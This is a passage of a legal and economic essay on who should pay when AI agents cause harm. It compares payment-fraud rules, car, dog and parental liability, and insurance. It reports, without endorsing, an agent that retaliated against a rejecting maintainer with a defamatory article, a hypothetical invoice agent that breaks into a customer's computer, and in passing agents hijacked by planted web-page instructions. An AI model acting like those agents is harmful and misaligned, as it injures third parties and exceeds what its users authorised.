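The rule may have cost nearly as much as it saved. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, against the £73 million reduction in scams. After allowing for scams not yet reported and the rise in international scams, it estimates a net result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. These figures leave out victims' distress, and including it would favour the rule.

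The latest figures from the PSR (2026), which run to 31 March 2026, show no sign that users become careless when liability shifts away from them, which is a common objection to such a shift. Over the first 18 months of the refund rule, firms refunded 88% of the money lost to scams it covers, or £316 million, including a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. They rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and 2% in the latest quarter.

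Rejected claims are a crude measure of customers' carelessness, because they also depend on each firm's policy. Frontier Economics found that one firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground, while others rejected none. A survey also found that only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule, so most could not have become less careful because of it. Carelessness could still grow as awareness spreads. The PSR plans to consult formally on changes to the policy in December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

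The British evidence supports making agent platforms liable, since payment firms that became liable for more losses built more protections. It is much less relevant to residual developer liability, under which developers would pay only what a poorer party could not. British payment firms are instead the first to bear the loss, though they can refuse a customer's claim if the customer was careless enough.

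### Recording consent instead of preventing harm

Victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams authorise the payments themselves, unlike victims of ordinary bank fraud. When a customer's authorisation is enough to protect the bank from liability, the bank has more reason to record it clearly than to ask whether the customer is being deceived. The 2024 rule largely removed that protection, and firms put more effort into stopping payments that customers had approved.

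Anderson saw the same danger in laws on digital signatures. If someone forges a signature, these laws move the loss from the bank that relied on it to the person who supposedly signed. The bank built the signature system and could make signatures harder to forge, but it no longer pays when forgeries succeed.

Agents make consent very easy to collect, because a platform can show an "Allow this login?" prompt and store the answer. The prompt prevents a break-in if the owner of the invoice firm reads it and refuses, but if the owner clicks "yes" without reading, it only produces evidence of consent.

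Suppose a court would make the platform pay for the $400,000 loss unless the user had approved the login. With a 1% yearly risk, the platform expects to pay $4,000 per user. The $600 safeguard would cut this to $2,000. Now suppose an approval box costs $50, appears before nine in ten of the harmful logins, and users always approve. The box would cut the platform's expected payments to $400 without preventing any break-ins. The safeguard would then save the platform only another $200, so the platform would not build it, and the risk to third parties would remain at 1%.

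This problem is worst under rules that divide the loss according to who authorised what, including negligence and the log-based approach that Yao proposes. When courts use records of user approval to assign blame, platforms learn which clicks to collect. A court could weaken this incentive by giving an approval little weight unless the platform showed that its prompts had reduced accidents. How often users actually consider such prompts would then be a central question in the case.

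Strict user liability removes part of the problem, since the victim can collect from the user whether or not the user approved the login. But the platform would still want a record of the approval in case the user sued for repayment, blaming a defect in the agent. Under residual developer liability, the user's approval would not reduce the $350,000 the developer owes the victim, so the developer would have reason to add an approval box only if it prevented enough break-ins to justify its cost.

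## Whether users can be found and can pay: the example of vehicle owners

Strict user liability works only if victims can identify the user and collect from them. In the invoice case, the customer knows which firm was demanding payment, but the firm can pay only an eighth of the loss. Other victims may never learn whose agent harmed them. Lawmakers faced both problems when cars became common, since an injured pedestrian might not know the driver and the driver might have no money. Many made the car's owner liable and made owners easy to trace.

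### Owners who pay for other people's driving

California's Vehicle Code section 17150, a permissive-use statute, makes owners liable for negligent driving by anyone who uses their vehicle with their permission, express or implied. If a woman lends her car to a neighbour who runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue them both, even if she had every reason to trust the neighbour.

Florida's courts reached a similar result without a statute. The Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis *Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (2019) explains that the doctrine first covered fire, water and poisons. The state's supreme court extended it to cars in 1920, and by 2018 it also covered golf carts and a construction loader. In a 1990 case, a man leased a car and lent it to a friend, who killed someone in an accident. The leasing company had to pay, although it had not caused the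 accident. The court wanted "greater financial responsibility to pay for the carnage on our roads."

This reasoning differs from the employer analogy. In *Meister v. Fisher*, a case about a golf cart, the Florida Supreme Court said that the doctrine rests on the "practical fact" that the owner of something capable of causing death should answer for its misuse, rather than on agency. Someone who thinks AI agents are nothing like employees could therefore still accept a rule modelled on car ownership. Florida's courts would probably not extend their own doctrine to AI agents, though. They ask whether the thing is a motor vehicle, whether people often operate it near the public, how dangerous it is compared with things already covered, and how heavily the legislature regulates it. Software for chasing invoices does badly on most of these tests.

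Both American rules also require a careless driver, even though the owner need not be at fault. An AI agent has no driver, and courts have no settled way to find the agent itself negligent, so copying either rule would leave victims with much the same problem they have under vicarious liability.

Germany's rule is closer to strict user liability. Under section 7 of its Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle pays for injury and damage caused by its operation, whether or not anyone drove badly. The main defence is that an extraordinary outside event, such as a natural disaster, caused the harm. The keeper is whoever runs the car on their own account and decides how it is used, which is usually but not always the legal owner. Similarly, the user of an AI agent is the person it acts for, whoever owns the software.

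| Rule | Must a driver be at fault? | Usual limit on what the owner or keeper owes |
|---|---|---|
| California permissive use | Yes | Long set at $15,000 for one person, $30,000 per accident and $5,000 for property |
| Florida, private owner who lends a car | Yes | $100,000 for one person, $300,000 per accident and $50,000 for property, plus up to $500,000 if the driver is poorly insured |
| Germany, ordinary car | No | €5 million for deaths and injuries, €1 million for property |

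Florida excuses owners from liability in three situations: a thief was driving, a repair shop had the car, or the owner had in practice already sold it. The first two have counterparts among agents. A criminal can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page it reads, which is rather like stealing a car. The developer of a hosted agent always has some control over it, as a repair shop does over a car left there, because the developer can change the agent's model at any time. A statute on strict user liability would have to specify who pays in each case. Excusing users whenever a criminal hijacks their agent would give them less reason to keep it away from untrusted websites, much as excusing owners after every theft gives them less reason to lock their cars. German law deals with this by holding a vehicle's keeper liable if the keeper's carelessness made the unauthorised use possible.

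### What makes owner liability work

A number plate connects a car to a name in a public register, so a witness who remembers the plate doesn't need to know who was driving. Because insurance is compulsory, the named person can usually pay something, and in Germany the victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. Britain and Germany also have funds, financed by insurers, that compensate victims of uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund could help people harmed by unidentified AI agents, but it would give nobody a reason to supervise an agent better.

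Caps make the risk easier to insure but reduce what victims can recover. California's caps, set out in *Vehicle Code section 17151*, apply to an owner who is liable only because of ownership. If an agent destroyed $400,000 worth of records, a user protected by a $5,000 property cap would lose even less than the invoice firm, which stands to lose $50,000.

Florida's cap is more carefully designed. Under the Florida Statutes' *Definitions; minimum insurance required* (2024), a private lender can owe up to another $500,000 for economic losses if the borrower has less than $500,000 of cover. Whatever the victim recovers from the borrower or the borrower's insurer reduces this extra amount. The lender thus pays when the driver cannot, much as a developer would under residual developer liability. If a similar rule treated the platform as the lender and the uninsured invoice firm as the borrower,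 the customer could recover its full $400,000.

A low legal minimum can leave victims with little protection. The same law sets Florida's basic standard for a driver's ability to pay at $10,000 for one person's injuries, $20,000 for everyone hurt in a crash and $10,000 for property. Those amounts might cover a dented car, but not a long hospital stay.

### The exemption for rental firms

In 2005 Congress freed car rental and leasing companies from liability based on ownership alone. The Graves Amendment, named after Representative Sam Graves, passed the House by 218 votes to 201 as part of a highway bill. Insurance Journal's *Federal Law Puts Brakes on Vicarious Liability for Auto Rental Firms* (2005) reports Graves's claim that damage awards were costing rental customers $100 million a year. Representative Jerrold Nadler objected that many New Yorkers own no car and so carry no car insurance.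 If one of them rented a car and injured someone, the victim might find nobody able to pay.

The amendment, in the U.S. Code's *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*, does not protect a rental company that was itself negligent or committed a crime, so a company that hands the keys to a visibly drunk customer can still be liable. But the victim now has to prove that the company was careless, and the company no longer pays for the ordinary risk that some of its customers drive badly.

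Supporters of the old state laws thought this would make roads more dangerous. A witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that state lawmakers had kept rental companies liable because they felt this was needed to encourage safety. That is plausible, since a company that pays for crashes has a reason to turn away customers with bad driving records and to buy cars with better brakes. But no study seems to have measured whether crashes became more common after 2005, or whether owner liability reduces crashes. A comparison between states should be possible, because only some of them made rental companies pay before the amendment.

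There is more evidence about drivers' own liability. Some American studies link no-fault laws, which limit when injured people can sue the driver, to more traffic deaths, although other studies have found no such effect. The research that found the increase also suggests that drivers take less care once they have insurance, which would count against making insurance compulsory. Even when insured, drivers have strong reasons to avoid a crash, including the risk of being killed. Someone whose agent breaks into a stranger's computer faces no such danger, so liability, and any weakening of it by insurance, may matter more for users of agents than for drivers.

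AI platforms could also cite the rental exemption as a precedent, since they too provide a useful machine to customers whose conduct they do not choose. Their case is weaker, though, because a platform can record every step an agent takes and stop it partway through, whereas a rental company in 2005 knew little about what happened after the car left the lot.

### When the car drives itself

Requiring a car's owner to pay for the driver's mistakes makes less sense when the car drives itself. Britain has passed two laws to deal with this. Under the first, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. It can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer, rather than the victim, has to work out whether a sensor, a software update or a passenger was to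 blame. It is better suited to this because it handles many similar claims and can notice that they involve the same software. It can refuse or limit cover if the policyholder altered the software or knowingly failed to install an essential safety update.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with offences. While a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, and a company authorised by the government is responsible for its behaviour. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think tank's proposal for AI agents, draws on both Acts. It acknowledges that the Acts had produced little evidence by then, because self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads.

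When Germany changed its traffic law to allow automated driving, it kept vehicle keepers liable and doubled the caps on their liability for accidents involving the automated system, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. For cars with no driver, a 2021 law also requires the keeper to arrange for a human technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely. The keeper's insurer can seek repayment from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

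Despite their differences, in both the British and German systems a victim usually collects from the car's insurer, which can then pursue the manufacturer. If strict user liability came with compulsory insurance, the customer in the invoice case could recover its $400,000 the same way. Without the insurance, users would have the same liability as a German keeper but no insurer to pay the claim.

### The verdict against Tesla

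American courts have heard cases about cars that only partly drive themselves. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

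In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026). The two compensatory awards are Tesla's third of a total loss of about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The other two thirds of the loss is about $86 million, which hardly any driver could pay. If only the user had been liable, most of the compensation would have gone unpaid.

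In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Electrek reports that Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

Tesla argues that McGee alone was to blame, and four business groups support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They say that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had named three missing safeguards: a block on using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The groups reply that these were not standard at the time, and that cars with this kind of automatic braking might brake for hazards that were not there and cause other collisions. They warn that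 companies will drop useful safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others.

The worry about incentives is reasonable when a court asks for something nobody knew how to build. It is weaker for a restriction on where a system can operate, because a maker who knows that its system is unreliable on some roads can switch it off there. A developer can likewise block an agent tested only on internal spreadsheets from logging in to strangers' computers, even if the user insists. The problem of checking that a driver is paying attention also arises with agents, because users click approval prompts without reading them.

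The case shows that a jury can put much of the blame on a careless user and still find that the maker should have expected some of that carelessness. Even if the verdict survives, though, it will not settle who pays for harm caused by AI agents. The case was about a defective product and physical injury, and the large punitive award depends on how the court judges Tesla's conduct.

### Liability by level of autonomy

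Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for agents, modelled on those for cars. At levels 1 and 2, an agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and most liability stays with the user. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move to the developers, among whom Interface includes everyone who shapes the agent's abilities. At level 5, the agent decides what to do and how with little human involvement, and developers bear more of the liability. The proposal mostly concerns what counts as reasonable care under negligence, but Interface thinks strict liability might suit level 5 and possibly some agents at level 4.

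This approach is attractive because developers would gain by giving users real control. If developers owed a higher standard of care for level 5 agents, they might prefer to sell an agent that asks before spending money. The invoice agent chose its own methods and nobody approved the break-in, so it would probably be level 4 or 5, and most of the loss would shift away from the firm.

The levels are hard to apply, however. Interface itself is inconsistent about level 3, saying first that responsibility begins to shift there and later that the user is still in charge. It also acknowledges that researchers have no settled way to measure an agent's autonomy. Cars are easier to classify because a regulator can test a model and authorise it for certain roads, whereas a user can approve each of an agent's steps in the morning and let the same agent run alone in the afternoon.

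A larger problem is that users can choose how much control they keep. If less control means less liability, a user can reduce what they owe by turning off every approval prompt and leaving the agent unsupervised. Interface recognises this danger and concludes that neither the user nor the developer should escape liability completely. Its rule would be better if it based liability on how much control the product offered, whether or not the user exercised it. A user who ignored a working approval step would remain liable, while a developer who provided no usable one could not blame the user for failing to supervise.

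The Tesla case shows another weakness in a rule based on levels. Autopilot required constant attention from the driver, so a comparable agent would fall near the bottom of the scale, where the user bears most of the liability. Yet some of the worst accidents may come from products that need supervision but tempt users to look away. The rule should still let victims show that the design encouraged the user's carelessness.

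### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Number plates let people trace a vehicle to its owner, but most agents still carry nothing that identifies their user. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free charting tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project required a human to take part in new contributions and understand them. The agent then researched his past work and published an article, with some invented details, accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom".

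Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, wrote that whoever deployed such an agent was responsible in theory, but that in practice it was impossible to find out whose computer it was running on. The agent used OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install without registering. Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an unverified X account. No central company controlled such agents or could shut them down.

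The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator as calling the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single AI company could see everything the agent was doing.

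The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication, and afterwards told the agent only that it "should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared. Its personality file included instructions not to stand down and to push back against bullying by humans or AI, but no instruction to attack anyone.

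Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one victim's estimates, based partly on an anonymous account that nobody could check. Under strict user liability, it would matter less whether the operator directed the attack, because the operator would be liable either way. But strict liability might not apply to this case in the United States, where the constitution generally requires some fault before a court can award damages for defamation on a matter of public concern. The operator was probably careless enough to meet that requirement, but Shambaugh did not know whom to name in a claim.

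"Impossible" is probably too strong, because a court could order the website that hosted the code and the companies that supplied the models to hand over account or payment records. Shambaugh also found clues to the operator's location and background, which he chose not to publish. The main obstacle is cost, since few people would pay lawyers to pursue several companies over one insulting article, and the records might lead only to a false name and a prepaid card. If the operator had used an open model on a home computer, there would have been fewer records to request.

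A low chance of being caught weakens liability, just as having little money does. In the earlier example, an invoice firm that took no precautions expected to pay $500 a year, because it had a 1% chance of losing its $50,000. If victims could trace only one firm in ten, that expected payment would fall to $50. Courts could make up the difference for a rich company by awarding ten times the damages whenever it was caught. This would not work on the invoice firm, because ordinary damages would already take all its money.

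### Identifiers for agents

Interface recommends labelling agents so that people know when they are dealing with one, logging what agents do, and creating registers for the most autonomous agents. It cites work by Alan Chan and colleagues on making agents visible, meaning that others can know "when, where, how, and by whom" particular agents are being used.

An agent's identifier could work like a number plate. A platform would check who the user was and give the agent an identifier that is hard to forge. The agent would present it to each website it visited, and the website would record it. If the agent caused harm, the victim could take the recorded identifier to a court, which could order the platform to name the user. Most platforms already hold the user's payment details, so the main extra work would be persuading websites to read and store the identifiers.

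This would help least with the people who most want to hide. Someone running free software at home can remove the credential. Police can see that a car has no plate and stop it, but an agent with no identifier looks much like a person using a browser. To keep such agents out, a website would have to refuse every visitor who could not prove that they were a registered agent or a human. Everyone who uses the internet would then lose some privacy, including people who have never run an agent.

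Users of registered agents would lose some privacy too. If an agent showed the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records and learn that the same person had asked about a divorce, a tumour and a political protest. A different identifier for each website would prevent most of this, as long as only the platform could connect them. But the platform's list would still attract hackers and governments. The operator of MJ Rathbun also said that the isolated machine and separate accounts were meant to keep personal data from leaking. These precautions are sensible for anyone who runs an agent, but they also made this one hard to trace.

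A deposit would avoid some of these problems. One reader of Shambaugh's account suggested that software projects charge agents the equivalent of $100 in Bitcoin for each contribution. If projects returned the money to well-behaved agents, users would have something to lose, and projects wouldn't need to identify them. Another reader wondered whether an agent might extort the fee from someone. A $100 deposit would deter minor misconduct better than serious harm, and a deposit large enough to cover destroyed business records would exclude most honest users.

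Registration therefore seems most useful for powerful actions, such as moving large sums or logging in to other companies' systems. Banks and businesses already check who is asking to do these things. They could require an identifier from agents without requiring one from everyone who reads a web page.

### Insurance for harm by agents

Even when a victim can find the user, insurance may not cover the loss. Small American businesses often buy general liability insurance with a limit of $1 million per accident. The standard policy does not count electronic data as tangible property, so it would probably not cover the destroyed records in the invoice case, even though the limit seems high enough.

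Since January 2026 insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by Verisk, whose policy forms much of the American industry uses. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for the last group, which includes the kind of claim Shambaugh might have brought. The exclusions are optional, so two firms running the same agent may have very different protection. Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks on the policyholder, so a firm whose own agent attacked someone else would probably face a dispute over whether its policy applies.

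Some insurers sell specialised cover for AI. In 2025 Armilla, working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy for legal claims caused by AI systems that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits agents against its own safety standard and links insurance to the results. Advertised limits for such cover reach tens of millions of dollars. These products mostly suit companies that build AI or use a lot of it, so someone who wants an agent to book a fitness class is unlikely to buy one.

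Audits can make safer agents cheaper to insure, but insurers have too few claims to know how well their prices match the risk. *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, a Casualty Actuarial Society article that tells Shambaugh's story to actuaries, calls such questions "uncharted waters". A car insurer can use ten years of accidents to price next year's policies, but an agent's past claims become a poor guide when its developer replaces the model every few months.

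Agents that share a model can also fail together. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single fault could affect many applications. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $400,000 loss. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $40 million, and almost certainly fewer than 140, which would cost $56 million. If instead there is a 1% chance each year that one fault makes all 10,000 firms' agents cause that loss, the average yearly cost is still $40 million, but the insurer could owe $4 billion in a single year. It would have to charge more, limit its payments or refuse cover.

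### Whether cover should be compulsory

Weil and colleagues argue for requiring insurance for some uses of AI, partly because it would guarantee victims a minimum of compensation. Three of the seven authors worked for a Japanese insurance group, which could gain from such a requirement, but the argument does not depend on who employed them. Users with little money are the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily, because they would be paying to protect victims more than themselves. The invoice firm would have to pay about $4,000 a year for insurance, before the insurer's own costs, to remove a risk that costs it only $500.

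If the firm had to buy that policy, its owner would stop using the agent if it saved the firm less than the premium. An owner who valued the agent more would look for ways to lower the premium. The $600 login safeguard would reduce the expected harm by $2,000. If insurers charged less for agents with the safeguard, it would be worth buying even for a user with far less than the $120,000 needed to make it worthwhile without insurance. Developers would then have a reason to offer it. A flat premium would achieve much less, because it would discourage use but give nobody a reason to prefer the safer agent.

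The usual objection to insurance is that insured people take less care because somebody else pays. It is strongest for rich users, who had the whole $400,000 to lose before they bought a policy. The invoice firm already had too little at stake to check its agent's plans, so insurance would reduce its care very little. An insurer could even encourage checking with a discount, if it could verify that users really checked. Car insurers lower premiums for safe driving, and insurers could learn more from an agent's log than from a driver's accident record. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, would also keep some of the policyholder's money at stake.

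Somebody would have to enforce the insurance requirement. Platforms could refuse to run an agent until its user showed proof of insurance, or they could buy a single policy for all their users and include the cost in the subscription. A group policy would be cheaper to administer, but the platform would have to charge more for risky tasks, or every user would bear the cost equally.

Florida tried a version of the first approach in 2019, after its supreme court had held the owner of a leased construction loader liable for an injury its operator caused. A company that leases out such equipment is now not liable for the operator's negligence if the written lease requires insurance and the company obtains proof of it. The policy can provide either $250,000 per injured person, $500,000 per accident and $100,000 for property, or a combined limit of $750,000. According to the Florida House of Representatives,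 the leasing company keeps its protection even if the customer later lets the policy lapse.

An AI platform with the same protection would check for insurance once and have little reason to check again. In the invoice case, a policy with $100,000 of property cover and the firm's own $50,000 would leave the customer $250,000 short, while the combined limit would pay the whole loss. Lawmakers who borrowed the idea would do better to end the platform's protection on the day the user's cover ended. A platform can suspend the agent that same day, while the owner of a loader on a distant building site cannot stop its use so quickly.

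## Whether strict liability makes dog owners and parents more careful

Dogs and children, unlike ordinary cars, act on their own, as AI agents do. The law on who pays for the harm they cause can be used to test an assumption behind strict user liability, that people who must pay for every injury will try harder to prevent injuries.

### One free bite

Under the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that that particular dog was dangerous. Lawyers call this the "one free bite" rule. The name is a slight exaggeration, because an owner whose dog lunges at every visitor has reason to know it is dangerous even if it has never bitten anyone.

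Associated Press' *New York High Court Dismisses Dogbite Lawsuit* (2011) describes a case in which a dog broke her leash, ran into the street and collided with a cyclist, who went over his handlebars. The court dismissed the claim under the rule because the dog had no record of chasing bicycles or running into the road.

From 2006 until April 2025, New York's courts did not let the victims of pets sue for ordinary carelessness. The state's highest court then allowed such suits again, in a case about a dog that injured a postal worker (Russell and Mann, 2025, *Court Overrules Bard and Restores Negligence Liability for Domestic Animal Attacks*). A victim can now try to prove that the owner knew the dog was vicious, that the owner was careless, or both. Insurance Journal's *New York High Court Unleashes Expanded Liability for Pet Owners* (2025) warned owners and insurers that they faced more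 liability as a result.

Many states have dropped the knowledge requirement by statute. A California owner is liable for a bite if the victim was in a public place or lawfully on private property. This rule protects a letter carrier but not a burglar (Info Nexus, *Dog Bite Liability Laws*). Villa (2024), a guide for people adopting pets, lists 16 states that still use the one-bite rule, but some of them fit the label only loosely. Maryland is on the list, although since 2014 its courts have presumed that the owner knew the dog was dangerous unless the owner proves otherwise.

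Wild animals fall under a stricter rule. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, imagines a farmer whose pet wolf escapes and kills two of a neighbour's chickens. The farmer must pay even if the wolf had always been tame. If the animal were a Chihuahua, the neighbour might get nothing without showing that it had been violent before. Lior explains that keeping a wild animal exposes other people to an abnormal risk. Liability depends on how dangerous the species is, whatever the owner's experience with the individual animal.

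If the agent in the invoice case had never broken into anything before, the firm would owe the customer nothing under the one-bite rule unless the owner had been careless. It would owe everything it had under a statute like California's or the rule for wolves. Anyone who cites dogs as a precedent for strict user liability therefore has to mean the statutes, because under the common law owners usually aren't liable the first time their dog hurts someone.

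### Fines, breed bans and bite rates

Researchers could compare American states that have strict dog-bite statutes with those that don't, but the comparison would be difficult because states count bites differently and also differ in their dogs, their housing and how readily people see a doctor. The better-known studies look at fines, dangerous-dog programmes and breed bans instead.

Nancy Clarke and David Fraser surveyed 36 Canadian municipalities for a study published in 2013. Municipalities that issued more tickets to dog owners tended to report fewer bites, while those with breed-specific laws did no better than those without. Ticketing may explain only part of the difference, since a town that enforces its dog rules may also do more to teach children how to behave around dogs.

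Officials in Multnomah County, Oregon, tried something close to an organised version of the one-bite rule. Once a dog had threatened or hurt someone, they classified it by what it had done and ordered the owner to restrain it, with stricter conditions for worse behaviour. The share of these dogs that hurt someone again reportedly fell from 25% to 7%. Owners may take more care when an official tells them their dog is dangerous and exactly how to restrain it.

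Studies of breed bans have had mixed results. Denmark banned 13 breeds in 2010, and a study of 2,622 bites treated at a hospital in Odense found no effect. In the Canadian province of Manitoba, where towns banned pitbulls at different times, hospital admissions for bites fell from 3.47 to 2.84 per 100,000 people a year. The evidence of a benefit was better for people under 20 than for the population as a whole.

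The closest thing to a test of liability comes from Spain, which required owners of dogs classed as dangerous to buy liability insurance and get a licence. In Catalonia, hospital admissions for bites fell by 38% between 1997–99 and 2006–08, as the new rules came in. But several rules changed at once, and the researchers had no comparison region. Leash laws are also hard to assess, because many bites happen inside homes, where owners rarely use leashes.

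None of these studies isolates the effect of strict liability, but there are reasons to expect it to be small. A national survey in 2001–2003 suggested that about 885,000 Americans a year needed medical care for a dog bite. Home insurers received 16,919 claims for dog-related injuries in 2003, or roughly one for every fifty such bites. Many victims belong to the owner's own family and would never sue. Still, an owner who considered the odds would conclude that most bites cost the owner nothing, regardless of the liability rule.

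### Insurers and landlords

According to the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, dog-related claims cost American home insurers $1.57 billion in 2024. Insurers received 22,658 claims, about a third more than in 2003, while the average cost per claim had risen from $19,162 to $69,272. These figures reflect medical bills, legal settlements and the number of dogs as well as how careful owners are. The 2024 total comes to about $17 for each of the country's roughly 90 million dogs, which is too little to deter many families from getting one.

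Some insurers try to influence which dogs people choose by refusing to cover pitbulls, Rottweilers and a few other breeds. Others ask only whether the dog has bitten anyone. A breed exclusion may persuade a family to choose a different dog, but a family that keeps its pitbull is uninsured, and anyone the dog injures may collect nothing. New York and Nevada have barred home insurers from turning owners away solely because of their dog's breed.

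A similar exclusion could have more effect on AI agents. Thousands of unconnected breeders produce pitbulls, so none of them would lose much business if an insurer refused to cover the breed. If an insurer refused to cover agents that run on a particular model, all the lost customers would come from one company. The exclusion would still have the same flaw, because users who kept the model would be uninsured.

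Extending liability beyond the owner can change behavior quickly. In 2012 Maryland's highest court made pitbull owners strictly liable, along with landlords who knew that a tenant kept one. A Baltimore housing cooperative with about 1,500 homes responded by telling residents to get rid of their pitbulls or face eviction. Two years after the ruling, the legislature replaced it with the presumption that now applies to dogs of every breed.

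The cooperative didn't need to know how to train dogs, because it could demand their removal, including the gentle ones. A platform that became strictly liable for its customers' agents might similarly ban whole categories of task, such as debt collection. That would reduce harm, but it would also hurt the many firms whose agents would never have broken into anything.

### Pomeranians, pitbulls, foxes and wolves

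Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, sorts AI agents by comparing them to dogs and their wild relatives. In *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, a 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette, Weinstock rates agents by how dangerous they are and by their "domesticity", meaning how closely they are tied to a responsible party who can control them.

| Type | Danger | Responsible owner | Weinstock's example |
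|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a discount the airline did not want to honour |
| Pitbull | High | Yes | Military AI systems |
| Fox | Low | No | The agent that spread false rumours about a software volunteer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

Strict user liability could work only for AI agents that resemble owned dogs, because a wild animal has no owner to sue. Fang's owner was standing in the next field, but Weinstock's wolf had no owner. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes the same divide, in which the law either traces a harm to someone who can answer for it, as it does with owned animals, or treats it as an act of God.

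The fox is a doubtful analogy for the MJ Rathbun case, because that agent had an operator, who eventually came forward. The agent was more like a dog whose owner had removed its collar. Better identification would help with such agents, but not with one that has no owner.

Weinstock believes that ownerless agents are a real possibility. Agents can set up other agents, and after thousands of layers nobody may be able to trace the one that did the damage to a person. Other agents may keep running after their users have forgotten them, like stray dogs. Somebody usually pays for the computer an agent runs on, so a court could start by tracing the payments. That would fail if the agent had stolen the computing power or earned the money itself.

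Weinstock would bring foxes and wolves under control by giving advantages to agents with an owner. A bank's website could turn away any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. Weinstock also raises the possibility of giving agents something like incorporation, so that victims could sue them. The victims would still go unpaid unless the agents had money.

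The scale for danger is more useful to lawmakers, but it needs adjusting. A pitbull ranks as dangerous whoever owns it, while an agent's rank depends partly on its user. Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, and the user usually decides whether to grant it. The same model may be like a Pomeranian when it drafts the invoice firm's letters and like a pitbull once it has the firm's passwords. A statute could therefore make users strictly liable only for agents with certain kinds of access, which would give users a reason to withhold that access when a task did not need it.

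### A free bite for developers

Nichols (2023), in *The First Byte Rule*, argues that the law on animals, particularly dogs, should apply to AI because businesses could foresee their liability and courts would have plenty of precedents. According to Pearson, the proposal treats the developer as the dog's owner, who gets one free bite and is then strictly liable for further harm.

Pearson objects that developers do not control their models the way a dog owner controls a dog, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This objection is stronger for a chatbot that waits for questions than for an agent that chooses its own steps. Nichols concedes that harms by AI are also harder to sort into types than dog bites. If an agent has forged a court order to frighten one debtor, it's debatable whether that puts the developer on notice that the agent may break into another debtor's computer.

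The effect of a free-bite rule depends greatly on who gets the free bite. Suppose 10,000 firms run the same agent for ten years, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in every year, so that about 1,000 break-ins are expected in total. If each firm is exempt from strict liability for its first break-in, about 956 of them will be exempt and strict liability will cover only the other 44. Pearson's exception for users whose model has already done something similar would apply about as rarely.

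If the developer gets one free bite for the whole model, strict liability covers nearly all the break-ins. Copies of a model share its faults, so the first accident is a warning about every copy, whereas one Labrador's bite is weak evidence that another Labrador will bite. This is the best argument for Nichols's choice of the developer as the liable party, because the developer may have had dozens of warnings when a user who has never had an accident has had none.

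The rule would still need two changes. At about eight break-ins a month, a developer that took three months to learn of the first one would avoid liability for about 25, and it would have no reason to find out sooner. Courts could fix this by asking when the developer should have known, as they do with dogs. The second change is needed because developers often replace their models. If each new version counted as a new animal and the developer released one every three months, the first report on each version would arrive just as the next version's free bite began. A report on one version would have to count as notice for later ones until the developer showed that it had fixed the fault.

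### Parents who pay for their children

Under American common law, being a parent does not by itself make someone liable for harm a child causes. Parents are liable for their own carelessness, for example if they leave matches lying around when they know their child likes to start fires. State statutes add a limited form of liability without fault, mostly for damage a child does on purpose.

| Place | When parents pay | Limit |
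|---|---|---|
| Typical American state | The child does deliberate or malicious damage | $1,000 in Minnesota, $2,500 in Michigan and $25,000 in Texas; Hawaii has no cap |
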